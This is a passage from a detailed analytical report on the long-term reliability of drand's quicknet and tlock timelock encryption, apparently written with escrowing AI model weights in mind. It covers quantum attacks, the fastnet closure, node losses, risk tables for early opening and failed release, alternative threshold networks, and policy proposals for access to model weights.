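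None of these estimates is for BLS12-381, quicknet's curve, which would be somewhat harder to break. Its coordinates are 381 bits long, so Babbush and colleagues' rule of about 4.5 logical qubits per bit gives around 1,700, about 50% more than for bitcoin. The master secret, s, has only 255 bits, so the attack would take about as many steps as for bitcoin, but each step would involve longer multiplications and might take roughly twice as many gates. Quicknet's public key is in the larger group, G₂, but that doesn't make the attack harder, because every published signature gives the attacker the pair H(m) and sH(m) in the smaller group, G₁. A machine that could break bitcoin's keys would probably need only a modest upgrade to break quicknet.

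There may be little warning before a quantum computer can break the lock. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps as engineers solve particular problems, so the public may not see steadily larger keys being broken first. They think the first sign of a capable machine might be thefts on a blockchain. By then it would be too late to protect files that other people already hold.

Babbush and colleagues describe a similar problem with about 1.7 million bitcoin in an early type of address that exposes the owner's public key. Owners who still have their keys can move their coins to a safer system, but nobody can move coins whose keys are lost. Locked files are like these abandoned coins. Even if a company locked its weights again with a stronger method, anyone who kept the old copy could still open it with a quantum computer.

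Gailly and colleagues rejected time-lock puzzles partly because nobody can forecast advances in hardware and algorithms. Their own scheme largely avoids that problem over a few years, but over twenty years its earliest opening date also depends on a hardware forecast, and the estimates have been falling quickly.

### Post-quantum replacements

Researchers have designed encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers, and some are in everyday use. Most of these methods are for a single key holder, but a replacement for tlock has to let a group hold the key. In January 2026, at *MPTS 2026*, a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, teams gave 25 talks previewing shared-key methods they planned to submit to the agency. Several would let a group sign jointly with post-quantum signatures, and one, called Amber, would let a group share a post-quantum decryption key. Another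 team previewed threshold BLS, the kind of signature drand already uses, which is vulnerable to quantum computers.

Joint signatures alone wouldn't be enough for a new tlock, because each round's signature would also have to serve as its decryption key. With a shared decryption key, the operators could open each file when it came due, but they would have to know that every file exists and do work for each one. Gailly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were few quantum-resistant options for either threshold signatures or identity-based encryption, and left the problem to future work.

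A post-quantum randomness beacon is easier to build than a post-quantum timelock. *Post-Quantum Secure Decentralized Random Number Generation Protocol with Two Rounds of Communication* (Pham and Nguyen-An, 2025) describes a beacon based on lattice problems, which seem hard even for quantum computers. It works as long as fewer than half the participants are dishonest. But the participants create each value from fresh random contributions, so nobody can encrypt a message to a future value. A beacon like this could replace drand for lotteries and blockchains but not for timelocks.

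The lists of dated public keys that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996 might be a more practical start. That design doesn't require elliptic curves, so the agents could use existing post-quantum encryption, and they wouldn't have to generate keys together. But they would have to guard their future private keys for decades, and a threshold of them could still open a file early.

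## What happens to locked data if the network stops?

A locked file stays shut if quicknet isn't signing when the file's round comes. If enough operators still have their shares, they can produce the missing signature later, and the file can then be opened. If too many shares are gone, the file stays shut, at least until a quantum computer can open it.

### When the network pauses

Under its original settings, quicknet needed 12 of its 22 nodes, so it would stop if 11 were unreachable. In one attack drand considers, someone floods the nodes with traffic, and no new signatures appear until the attack ends or the operators move their machines to other internet addresses. The attacker has to cut the nodes off completely, because a node that can still collect partial signatures from the others, even one at a time, can assemble the round signature.

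After an outage, the nodes need twice as long as the outage lasted to catch up, so files due during that time also open late. Suppose quicknet stops for 30 days, starting on day 0. A file due on day 15 opens on day 40. A file due on day 60, a month after the restart, opens on day 70. The network is back on schedule on day 90.

Quicknet's rounds are unchained, so any 12 operators could let a reader decrypt sooner by signing the wanted round directly, without a running network. If the network had shut down in 2030, 12 people who had kept their key shares could still sign a 2046 round using a short program and email.

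The files are lost only if fewer than 12 shares from the same set survive, which with 22 nodes means losing at least 11. Shares from an earlier set could also recover the files if operators had failed to delete them, but that is not reliable. Operators might lose shares one at a time, through failed disks or companies that close without a handover. They might also delete their shares together, which drand tells users to expect if the League shuts down.

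If the League dissolved and its members abandoned their shares, nobody would be guarding the old servers, and anyone who gathered 12 shares could open every file at once. Deleting the shares would prevent early opening, but it would also guarantee that the planned release fails.

### How the League closed fastnet

The League has already closed one timelock network on purpose. It launched fastnet on 1 March 2023, and on 28 March drand announced that timelock encryption was ready for general use there. The announcement suggested using it to leave a bitcoin key to one's heirs. drand also told readers of the tlock paper that the public key would stay the same when new members joined, so a resharing couldn't leave their files permanently locked. But the League could still close the network, and on 3 July Romailler reported that it would.

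The cause was that fastnet's signatures used the wrong label, which a user had discovered with a C++ program. The label, called a domain separation tag, is an extra input to the hash function that turns a round number into a curve point. drand's programmers had written their code for signatures in G₂ and kept the tag in one global variable, so fastnet, whose signatures are in G₁, used the G₂ tag. A trial network that started in February didn't reveal the fault, partly because there were no official test values to compare the signatures with.

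The developers couldn't just correct the tag on the running network, because the new tag would send every round number to a different curve point, and the corrected signatures wouldn't open files that people had already locked. Romailler describes four options:

- Leave fastnet alone and document the fault. Standard software would have gone on rejecting its signatures, which would have discouraged new users.
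- Start a corrected network, quicknet, and keep fastnet running beside it. Nobody would have lost anything, but the load on the nodes would have risen by 90% and the developers would have had more old code to maintain.
- Start quicknet and shut fastnet immediately, leaving its users stranded.
- Start quicknet, wind fastnet down over several months and then shut it.

The League voted for the last option. This was a reasonable compromise for a lottery, since the organisers only had to switch to a new public key and the randomness was just as good. But someone who had already handed out a locked file couldn't switch that file to the new key. Only the first two options would have kept every file openable, and the League rejected them to make adoption easier and reduce maintenance.

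The plan was to reduce fastnet from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8, stop adding new ones, and then shut the network down in December 2023, after which League members would delete their shares. During the wind-down, 8 nodes instead of 11 could have opened locked data early, and 7 instead of 11 could have stopped the network.

Romailler warned that files locked to December or later would never open, because the network wouldn't produce the signatures needed to unlock them. He advised developers to tell their users to lock such files again on quicknet. Anyone can check a drand signature and pass it on, so the drand team doesn't know who all the users are and couldn't warn them itself. A user who had locked a file in a web browser and never read drand's blog had no way of learning about the deadline, and neither did an heir who had only the locked copy.

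Nobody knows how many files the closure stranded, if any. fastnet was four months old when the League announced the closure, and few people are likely to have used it for long locks. People have been able to use quicknet for long locks for more than three years.

### When did fastnet stop?

The best date is 31 October 2024, the last deadline that drand announced. The other dates come from earlier plans or a publishing error.

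Romailler's original post gave December 2023 as the closing date. By October 2023, drand expected to remove three more nodes in November and close the network "most likely" in the first quarter of 2024, but that date slipped too. The League had planned to practise by shutting down a test version, testnet-g, before fastnet, but McClurg lists testnet-g among the networks that were running in February 2024.

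A second version of Romailler's July announcement, *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet*, replaces "in December 2023" with "as soon as possible". It describes him as a co-founder, presumably of Randamu, so someone probably edited it after December 2023. Both versions include the warning about files locked to December.

A later notice from drand told users to move to quicknet by 31 October, and its summary gives the year as 2024. On drand's blog, the notice appears between the report on the February 2024 outage and McClurg's post-mortem of March 2025. A copy elsewhere on drand's website is dated 29 April 2025, but it contains only a one-line summary and placeholder text about a widget for displaying random values. drand's list of its 2025 blog posts includes no notice about fastnet, so April 2025 is probably when somebody copied the post to a new site.

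drand doesn't seem to have announced that the nodes actually stopped on 31 October, or that the members deleted their shares. If they didn't delete them, the files could still be opened, early or late, by any eight operators of the reduced group who had kept theirs.

The ten-month delay helped some users. A file locked until spring 2024 should have opened normally, although Romailler had already considered it lost. The delay also shows that a published closing date isn't reliable enough to plan around.

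### How a network wears down

A network can also approach its end without anyone deciding to close it. The League's main test network came close before its outage in February 2024. McClurg's account lets one follow the losses:

| When | What happened | Working nodes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Twelve operators reshare with a threshold of 7, but DIA Data and IPFSForce don't complete the ceremony | 10 |
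| January 2024 | cLabs misses an upgrade, and its old software can't connect to the new version | 9 |
| Around the same time | A new staff member at Ken Labs overwrites its key by mistake | 8 |
| 21 February 2024 | A software update breaks connections between the remaining nodes | too few to keep up |

The network looked normal from outside for the first nine months, because eight nodes can produce a signature just as twelve can. Then the team released a version of drand that left encrypted connections to other software on each operator's machine. If that failed, nodes fell back to unencrypted connections, so some nodes sent encrypted messages to others that expected plain ones. The network still produced occasional signatures, but not often enough to stay on schedule. Another test network, quicknet-t, had upgraded in January and stayed fairly stable.

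The operators kept their shares during the 45-minute outage, and the networks recovered once the team sent out a patch. The loss of four nodes is more worrying for a long timelock. None of them failed because an operator was dishonest or had decided to leave. cLabs had stopped giving useful responses. IPFSForce, which had missed the earlier ceremony, then couldn't start its node on the new version because its key file lacked a field that earlier upgrades would have added. Operators who fall behind may therefore find it harder and harder to return.

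A resharing would have restored the margin, but the team had to abandon that day's attempt, the second it had abandoned in a row. McClurg writes that after many ceremonies late in 2023 "everybody is feeling ceremony fatigue". The planned repair also carried some risk. Each operator had to run a command called "nuke" to clear the record of the failed ceremony and restore the previous state. A mistake in such an instruction, sent to every operator at once, could destroy more shares than would be lost through years of ordinary neglect.

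The main network probably wears down more slowly, because its members have already proved themselves on the testnet and it gets software only after testing. Version 2's week-long ceremonies should also make it easier for members to keep up. But resharings have gone wrong there too. According to drand's *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020), some nodes had trouble receiving their shares that September, and a new member, Tierion, couldn't join. In December, a bug prevented a resharing that would have expanded the network from 18 nodes to 22, according to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020). Neither problem interrupted the signatures.

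### How good is the uptime record?

The main network has a very good uptime record. The League shut its first network in July 2020 and started a new one "from scratch", with nine nodes and a threshold of five, according to drand (2020). In October 2023, drand said that the new network had gone three years "without missing a single beat", and McClurg gave its uptime as 100% in February 2024. The latest figure, from drand's status page, is 100.0% uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026, a period that includes most or all of the month in which Randamu closed.

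These figures come from the people who ran the network. The status page covers only the three main-network relays run by Protocol Labs, and checks whether they respond and have fresh values. Still, an outage would have been hard to hide, since Filecoin needs a new value for every block.

A prize-draw website, *Random winners anyone can check*, is one small sign that people still relied on quicknet in December 2026. It offered a draw using round 34,468,412, which was due at exactly 10:50 UTC on 2 December 2026, counting three seconds per round from quicknet's start. The site gave the same time for the draw. This shows that the site's developer trusted the schedule, but not that the round's signature appeared.

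For someone with a file locked until 2046, the number of operators who could still sign today would be a more useful measure than uptime. The League could publish that number after each resharing. Judged by uptime, the test network would have looked as healthy on 20 February 2024, the day before it stopped, as it had with ten working nodes. Outsiders can't count the nodes from the signatures, because the signatures are the same whoever signs.

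The uptime figures also don't count closures. The League has started five main networks since 2019 and shut two of them, the first after 13 months and fastnet after about 20 months. The first closure made no locked files unrecoverable, because timelock encryption on drand came later. In October 2023 drand said it might also retire the default network within 18 months, but that network was still running in 2026.

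### Could the operators rescue the files?

Suppose the League decides to close quicknet in 2035, when the company's model weights are still locked for another 11 years. The simplest solution would be to hand the master secret to other organisations through resharing. This needs a threshold of the old group, so the League would have to do it while at least 12 of its 22 nodes still worked, which might no longer be the case once members began to leave.

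A new group would also have to be willing to run the network mainly for the owners of old files, whom nobody can identify or charge. It would gain the power to open all of those files. The League could vet the newcomers, but a group that volunteers to take over a nearly abandoned key might want it for that power.

The handover could go wrong through a software flaw like the one McClurg reported, or through the kind of sabotage that Trail of Bits warned could destroy a key. The old group can guard against this by keeping its shares until the new group has signed a round. The old shares kept working after the failed ceremony of December 2020. But keeping them longer also gives a thief more time to collect them.

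The operators could instead publish the master secret. Nobody would have to run nodes any longer, but every locked file could be opened from that day, including weights that were supposed to stay locked for another 11 years. Opening early might be better than never opening for a letter to one's grandchildren, but it would be worse for a sealed security flaw or a dangerous model. The operators couldn't treat files differently according to their owners' wishes, because a locked file's header gives only the round and the network.

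A third possibility is to lock the data again on a new network, as Romailler advised fastnet's users to do. This takes little work, because the sender only has to lock the file key again and the encrypted weights don't change. But the sender must have kept either that key or the original data, and must hear of the closure in time. In the example, only the company could do this, so the researchers would again need the cooperation they had taken an encrypted copy to avoid needing. If a sender has died, or destroyed the key to make the lock binding, nobody can lock the data again.

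The operators could do something similar without the owners. Before closing the old network, each operator would compute its partial signature for every remaining round and lock it on the new network until that round's date. It would then publish the locked partial signatures and delete its share. When a date came, the new network's signature would open the partial signatures for that date, and anyone could combine 12 of them into the old network's signature. No one would have to see a complete signature early.

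One operator's locked partial signatures for twenty years of quicknet would take up about 40 gigabytes, at just under 200 bytes for each of about 210 million rounds. An ordinary desktop would lock them all in less than five days at the 539 locks a second that the tlock developers measured for their Go program. More than 12 operators should take part, because some partial signatures might be wrong and outsiders couldn't check them while they were locked.

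This method wasn't among Romailler's four options, and there is no software for it. A dishonest threshold of either group could still open the files early, and the files would depend on the new network surviving. But the method would avoid the extra load of running two networks, which was one of the League's reasons for closing fastnet. The League may face the same choice again if it ever replaces quicknet with a network that resists quantum computers.

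These rescues all require a threshold of operators, or an owner with the key, to act before the shares are gone. After that, only a quantum computer would help. The owner of a stranded fastnet file should therefore keep both the file and fastnet's public key, which drand published in its launch announcement.

### What the reader has to keep

Even if quicknet signs every round on time, a reader in 2046 still needs the locked file, the signature and a program that can use them.

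The reader is responsible for storing the encrypted file, since drand never receives it. For a terabyte of weights, this means paying for twenty years of storage and moving the data to new disks every few years. Several researchers can hold identical copies, which don't need to be kept secret, and only one needs to survive.

A reader who opens the file years after its date needs the signature for one particular round, which is tiny but may be easy to lose. drand's relays have to have kept it. While the network exists, the operators can recreate a missing signature. Once their key shares are gone, a file that had been openable for years could become unreadable. For example, the timelocked message that drand posted on Bluesky in June 2023 needs a fastnet signature. If the relays no longer serve fastnet, a new reader has to find someone who saved the signature.

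A library could prevent this problem at little cost by storing every signature quicknet produces. The signatures take up about half a gigabyte a year, so the full record until 2046 would fit on one small disk. Readers who had saved a copy of the public key could check each signature against it, so they wouldn't have to trust the library.

The decryption program may be the hardest part to preserve. On 16 September 2024, many Filecoin nodes stopped following their blockchain because they could no longer verify drand's values. Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024) traced the fault to the BLS library, the code that checks signatures, which developers had recently updated in Lotus, the software the nodes ran. The Lotus team released patches within about two and a half hours of the first report. Someone opening an old file alone in 2046 would have no such team to find a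 similar fault, and might conclude that the file or the signature was bad.

tlock's own format has already changed once. According to the README for the Go program by Gailly and colleagues, version 1.0.0 uses a different way of turning a hash into a number, and this broke compatibility with older files. drand tells users who locked files on the testnet before that version to install the old program. That is easy while the old program is still available online and still runs on current computers. For a long lock, the sender should store the program's source code beside the file, along with the tlock paper and a small test file whose round has already passed. Future readers could use the test file to tell whether their software works before they blame the lock.

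Services built on drand add further conditions for unlocking data. Aragon ZK Research's *TimeLock Cryptographic Service* lets users pick a date up to ten years ahead and gives them a public key in their preferred cryptographic scheme. It relies on drand and plans to publish the matching private key on its website when the date comes. Its users need drand to keep running until then, and they need the service, or someone who can do its job, to publish the key.

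## How do the two risks add up over decades, and can they be reduced together?

Raising a network's threshold makes early opening less likely but failed release more likely. In 2023, when Gailly and colleagues described the League, it had 23 nodes and a threshold of 13. At that size, 13 dishonest operators could have opened a file early, and the loss of 11 shares (23 − 13 + 1) would have prevented it from opening.

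### One network with independent operators

Suppose that each node has its own operator, that each operator has the same chance p of going wrong before the file's date, and that one operator's failure makes no other failure more likely. The chance that at least k of the n operators go wrong is then

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j operators from n. For early opening, p is the chance that an operator colludes and k is 13. For failed release, p is the chance that an operator loses its share and the League doesn't replace it, and k is 11.

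| Chance per operator | Early opening | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 8.1% | 28.7% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and going from 30% to 40% makes early opening eleven times as likely. The two risks can also have different rows. An operator is probably much more likely to go out of business in twenty years than to join a conspiracy, so 20% for collusion and 40% for loss might be a better guess than 30% for both. Failed release would then be the main danger by far.

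Raising the threshold makes early opening less likely and failed release more likely. If p is 30% for both risks, each has a 2.1% chance of happening at a threshold of 12. At 14, the chance of early opening falls to 0.2% and the chance of failed release rises to 12%. At 16, the chances are 0.01% and 38%.

Adding operators reduces both risks, as long as p is below one half. A network of 46 operators with a threshold of 24 would have a 0.14% chance of early opening and a 0.35% chance of failed release, again with p at 30%. But the League would need 23 more operators as reliable as the first 23, and no more likely to fail together.

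### When operators fail together

The League's operators share too much for their failures to be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that affects them all, and each operator's chance of going wrong is 75% if it happens and 25% if it doesn't. The average is still 30%, but the chance of early opening rises from 0.7% to 10%, and the chance of failed release is 11%. Both figures are close to the chance of the shared event. Doubling the network to 46 operators would leave them at about 10%.

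The shared event most likely to cause early opening is a software flaw, like the one in drand's resharing code in 2024 and 2025. A second implementation of drand would help, but StorSwift's Rust version, *drand-rs*, came with a warning not to use it on the main network before a security audit. The shared event most likely to cause failed release is probably a loss of funding or maintenance, since one Swiss association looks after the software and Filecoin is the only known funder.

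Laws are also a shared risk, though the League has some protection because its operators answer to rival governments. Randamu (2025) announced that Chengdu University of Information Technology had joined and would host a node. A court order that bound American and Swiss operators would probably not bind the university.

There are also fewer independent operators than nodes. According to drand, 18 organisations ran quicknet's original 22 nodes. The League now has 15 members. If each ran one node with a threshold of eight, both risks would be 5.0% at a 30% risk per operator. The early-opening risk would be seven times that for 23 independent operators.

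Security models for networks like drand usually assume that most of the nodes are honest. Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, points out that this assumption failed in the 2022 theft of $625 million from Ronin, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity. Choi also finds that attackers who corrupted nearly all of a beacon's nodes could bias the output of many other randomness beacons, but could only predict drand's. Predicting drand's values is enough to open a timelock early.

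### Twenty years of changing operators

The 5.5% figure for failed release assumes that the League never replaces a lost operator. Each operator's 30% chance of loss over twenty years is about 1.8% a year. If the League replaced lost operators at a quarterly ceremony, release would fail only if eleven disappeared within the same three months, which is practically impossible if they fail independently. The main risk is that the League closes the network or stops holding ceremonies.

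| Chance each year that the network closes | Chance that it closes within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 5% | 64% |

The League's own record suggests an even higher rate. It has closed two of its five main networks, or about one for every six or seven years of operation, adding the years of all five together. At that rate, a network would have about a one in twenty chance of lasting two decades. That is too pessimistic for quicknet, which has already outlived both closed networks. Each was less than two years old when the League replaced it with a better one. Two closures are too few to choose a row in the table, but they are a reason not to assume 1%.

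Resharing solves the problem of lost operators, but the 80 or so retired sets of shares that it would leave by 2046 give an attacker more chances. Suppose each retired share has a 30% chance of surviving and reaching the same collector. For one set, the chance that the collector gets 13 shares is 0.7%. For 80 independent sets, it is

1 − (1 − 0.00724)⁸⁰ ≈ 44%

At 20% per share, the chance is only 1%.

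The 80 sets aren't independent, because most operators stay from one quarter to the next, and one that deletes its old share properly once will probably do so again. If the same operators kept their shares every time, the 80 chances would amount to one, and the total would stay near 0.7%. For a given p, the true figure lies between the risk for one set and the risk for 80 independent sets. New members and changes of staff push it towards the higher figure, so a stable membership that deletes its shares carefully is safer than frequent turnover.

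### Nested and split locks

A user can lock the same file on more than one network. With nested locks, the user encrypts the file key on network A and then encrypts the result on network B. An attacker must then corrupt both networks to open the file early, but nobody can open it if either network shuts down before the release. The user could instead lock a separate copy of the file key on each network. The file can then be released even if one network shuts down, but an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them.

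With three networks, the user can reduce both risks. The user splits the file key with Shamir's method so that any two of three pieces recover it, and locks each piece on a different network. If each network has a chance x of failing in a particular way, the chance that at least two do is

3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³

This is smaller than x when x is below one half. The table uses three identical, independent networks, each with the figures from the 30% row.

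| Lock | Early opening | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| Nested on two networks | 0.005% | 10.6% |
| Either of two networks | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Any two of three networks | 0.016% | 0.9% |

The advantage of a two-of-three split shrinks as the networks become less reliable. If each network has a 46% chance of closing within twenty years, there is a 43% chance that at least two of the three close. If the lock is long enough to raise each network's chance of closing to 64%, the split fails 71% of the time, which is worse than using one network. For a lock that long, letting any one network open the file would protect the release better, but would roughly triple the risk of early opening.

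The League could provide a spare lock without help from the people who locked the files. The key ceremony that Breidenbach and colleagues designed for Chainlink, a company that connects blockchains to outside data, can copy a secret to a second group as a backup. The recipients don't have to send any messages, so they could be devices that stay offline. If the League copied quicknet's master secret to a second group of 23 with a threshold of 13, the effect on existing files would match the "either of two" row. drand's own resharing could do the same if the old group kept its shares. A backup group could also open everyone's files, including those of people who would rather accept a higher risk of failed release.

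### Which networks could serve today?

The second and third networks need different operators from the League. evmnet doesn't qualify because it belongs to the League, and neither does Aragon's timelock service, which needs the League's signatures. Aragon ZK Research says one honest participant in creating the service's key is enough to prevent its early discovery, but this doesn't help if the League closes. Randamu, drand's developer, also built dcipher, which was meant to be a separate threshold network. Sharing a developer with drand made dcipher a doubtful second choice even before Randamu closed.

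Seal, which Mysten Labs developed for the Sui blockchain, is the closest match to tlock and uses the same kind of identity-based encryption. In the example in Sui's *Seal Design*, the "name" used as the public key combines a date with the address of a small program on Sui. Once the blockchain's clock passes that date, the program approves requests, and Seal's servers give the decryption key to anyone who asks.

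On 18 June 2026, Ruby Nodes (2026) announced that Seal's committee had started work on the main Sui network with a threshold of five and eight operators: Mysten Labs, Ruby Nodes, Unconfirmed Labs, H2O Nodes, Natsai, Triton One, NodeInfra and Overclock. None is a known member of the League. The committee can change its members and keep the same public key, according to Sui's *Seal Server Overview*, so it has the same problem with retired shares.

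Seal has more ways to fail than drand because it doesn't publish keys on a schedule. In 2046, someone would have to request the key, and the Sui blockchain would have to be running to approve the request. Everyone who asks for the same program and date gets the same key, so the first reader could publish it for the others. Mysten Labs currently runs the server that collects the committee's answers and requires users to register for access, according to Sui's *Seal pricing*, although the design lets anyone run such a server. An owner who can still upgrade the program can change the date or refuse every request, so the sender should use a program that nobody can change.

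The Internet Computer, a blockchain that runs programs called canisters, has a similar service. Internet Computer's *VetKeys* describes a timelock in which a threshold of nodes creates a decryption key once a canister allows it. The service is live, and each key costs about 26 billion cycles, the network's unit of payment. The price can rise if more nodes join the group that produces the keys, so the developers recommend that canisters nobody can update offer more than the current price. The network refunds the difference. Anyone setting up such a canister today for a timelock ending in 2046 would have to guess how much it should offer then.

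Shutter, which also hides blockchain transactions until they are safe to reveal, has had trouble keeping its operators online. In August 2025, 0xAlex reported in *Keyper Compensation Program* that only six of the eleven operators of its general encryption service were online, three of them internal to the project. The service needed five to run, so losing two more would have stopped it. Members voted to pay each operator $50 a month for staying online at least 90% of the time and answering messages. Shutter DAO's proposal to renew the payments, *Keyper Compensation Program*, reported that about half the operators still missed the standard in September.

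The payments seem to have helped. Shutter DAO's *Keyper Compensation Payout (April-August 2026)* lists twelve operators who qualified for 60 monthly payments in five months, which is consistent with all twelve meeting the standard every month. But the standard allows an operator to be offline for more than five weeks a year. Since July 2026, Shutter has paid operators in its own token, so their pay would lose value when the project was in trouble.

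TACo, Threshold Network's access-control service, is a weaker candidate. Threshold Network's *What is TACo?* puts the network at about 150 nodes but describes their independence as "observable, but not provable". That is also true of the League. Threshold Network later decided to concentrate on Bitcoin and move away from a range of products that included TACo, according to its *Setting the Bitcoin Standard*.

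### What the real candidates would add

The two-of-three calculation changes when the networks differ in size. At a 30% risk per operator, Seal's five-of-eight committee has a 5.8% chance of opening files early and a 19.4% chance of failing to release them. Shutter's five-of-eleven service, with its 2025 settings, has a 21.0% chance of opening files early and a 2.2% chance of failing to release them. Shutter's threshold is less than half of its operators, which makes early opening more likely and failed release less likely.

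| Lock | Early opening | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| League alone | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| League and Seal, nested | 0.04% | 23.8% |
| Any two of League, Seal and Shutter | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| League, plus either Seal or Shutter | 0.2% | 5.9% |

With these networks, the two-of-three split roughly doubles the risk of early opening, because an attacker could ignore the League and corrupt five operators from each of the other two networks. That is ten operators in all, compared with thirteen for the League alone.

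The arrangement in the last row is more attractive for a file that must stay shut. The sender locks the file key once on Seal and once on Shutter, then locks both results on the League. A reader needs the League's signature and a key from either Seal or Shutter. This makes early opening about four times less likely and barely affects the release, but it doesn't protect against the League closing, because the file still can't be opened without it.

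These figures also assume the networks are independent, which isn't entirely true. All of them depend on money from the cryptocurrency industry, so a long slump could close several at once. Seal and the Internet Computer also use the same curve as quicknet, BLS12-381. A quantum computer that could break one could break all three, so nesting them would offer little protection against it. Sui plans to add post-quantum encryption to Seal, but that won't protect files already locked with the current version.

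### Adding a puzzle

A time-lock puzzle seems to complement a threshold network well because it needs no operators, but the order of the two layers matters. If the puzzle is the outer layer, anyone with the encrypted file can start solving it immediately, and once they finish, only the network protects the file. If the puzzle is the inner layer, nobody can start until the network's lock opens. Dishonest operators would then get a puzzle instead of the file, and the owner would have some time to react if anyone noticed.

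The puzzle would also delay honest readers, probably for much longer. The specialised chip that solved LCS35 was about 19 times as fast as the ordinary processor that solved it first. An inner puzzle that delayed a well-equipped attacker for one month would therefore delay a reader with an ordinary computer for about a year and a half.

The sender could instead use a puzzle as a fallback, so that either the network's signature or the puzzle's solution opens the file. Choi's Bicorn protocol for producing random numbers uses this idea. Each participant commits to a secret number in a form that others can recover with a slow calculation. The others need to do this calculation only if someone doesn't reveal their number on time, so a participant who refuses can't stop them from finishing.

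This works for Bicorn because the wait is short and the puzzles are new each time. A fallback for a twenty-year lock would have to withstand the fastest attacker for twenty years. If the gap between the fastest and ordinary machines were as large as it was for LCS35, an ordinary computer would need nearly four centuries. Even someone with the fastest machine would have to start now and keep it running until 2046 to open the lock on time. If they waited until the network closed in 2040, they would finish around 2060. Better hardware could shorten that, but it could also let attackers finish early. Choi warns that delay calculations of this kind are not yet widely used and that the assumptions about hardware speeds are relatively new.

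A puzzle that uses the 1996 design is also vulnerable to quantum computers, because a machine that could factor the puzzle's large number would reveal the shortcut that only the maker knows.

### Renewing short locks

The last option is to avoid long locks. A holder could lock the file for two years at a time and make a new lock before each one expires. If the network has a 3% chance of closing each year, the chance that it closes during a two-year lock is 6%, compared with 46% for a twenty-year lock. The holder could move the file to another network if the first one closed, and could switch to post-quantum encryption when it became available.

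Renewal suits a dead man's switch for bitcoin, because the owner can make the old key worthless, but it doesn't work for data. Anyone who keeps a copy of the first two-year lock can read the file after two years, even if the holder has renewed the lock. The holder therefore can't give the locked file to the people waiting for it. It could give them the file encrypted with an ordinary key and promise to timelock that key near the end, but before then it could refuse, lose the key or go bankrupt. Renewal replaces the risk that the network closes with the risk that the holder breaks its promise. It also gives the holder back the power to refuse, which the timelock was meant to remove.

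An independent trustee could renew the locks, but a trustee with the key could also open the file early. Splitting the key among several trustees would create another threshold network, probably with fewer members than the League and less public scrutiny.

A safer arrangement is to hand over a full twenty-year lock now and ask the holder to make a replacement if the network closes. The recipients would then depend on the holder only if the network closed. If the network had a 46% chance of closing and the holder a 50% chance of keeping its promise, the chance of failed release would be 23%. Each replacement adds another group that could open the file early, because the old locked copies still exist and the closed network's key shares may too.

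## Is tlock a suitable lock for AI model weights?

tlock suits a company that has decided to publish a model's weights to everyone within months and wants to make that decision binding. It is a poor fit for a promise to give particular governments or researchers the weights in twenty years. tlock opens a file for everybody, and the model may be worth little by then.

### Proposals to guarantee access

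Governments have a recent reason to want guaranteed access. On 2 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic let European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find security holes in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) use the episode in *Access is Not Safety* to argue that mid-sized countries should build frontier models together.

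A timelock wouldn't have helped the Europeans, because it opens on a set date and they needed a lock that would open when the service stopped. If Anthropic had handed over a locked copy on 2 June, it would have stayed locked for the whole 19 days unless someone had guessed the right date.

Microsoft has promised a backup of the kind they needed for its cloud services. According to The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans*, its president, Brad Smith, said the company would store copies of its code in Switzerland, and European partners would get the legal right to use them if a court forced Microsoft to suspend services. A year later, *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported that the company's contracts with European governments now included a promise to fight suspension orders in court. It didn't mention the Swiss copies.

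Nobody seems to have published a plan to lock AI weights with drand or tlock. The closest proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is labelled a work in progress. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. Nine founding countries would develop it together. If technically feasible, they would encrypt the weights and give each country a part, and it would take six countries to decrypt them. The purpose is to stop the United States from taking over the project, so the plan sets no date for opening the weights.

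The plan's key-sharing doesn't match its voting rules. Releasing weights would need two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, so it could veto any release. But any six of the other eight countries could combine their parts of the key and decrypt the weights without it.

*Safety cases we can check together* proposes something closer to a timed release. A developer would publish a hash of each model it deploys, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and put an identical copy in escrow on a reveal schedule fixed in advance. Outsiders could then check its safety claims later. The paper suggests releasing the copy once public models already exceed it on every risk the developer tracks. A timelock can't apply that rule, because somebody has to judge when the condition is met.

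*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a law requiring developers to release small versions of their frontier models after a set delay, which lawmakers could lengthen if the models turned out to be dangerous. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends that importing countries sign long-term contracts covering both models and computing power, and keep a weaker allied developer as a fallback.

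### Release to everyone or to a few

To limit the release to certain governments, the company would encrypt the file key to each one's public key and timelock the result.

This inner layer also makes early opening less dangerous. If drand's operators colluded, they would still need a recipient's private key to read the weights. The company could use post-quantum encryption for the inner layer today, so breaking quicknet with a quantum computer wouldn't be enough to read the weights either. The protection is weakest against the recipients themselves, though, and governments are also the parties most able to force operators to cooperate.

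The inner keys then need custodians for twenty years. A ministry could lose its key, or a coup could hand it to people the company would never have chosen. If the company names five governments and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking its key or the decrypted weights, the chance of at least one leak is 41%, and one leak is enough to make the release public.

The company could instead require any three of the five governments to combine their keys to open the file. The chance that three of them leak their keys is only 0.9%, but any three could now shut out the other two, and three that refused could block everyone. This arrangement also helps only until the file opens, because each government that took part may then have a full copy of the weights to leak.

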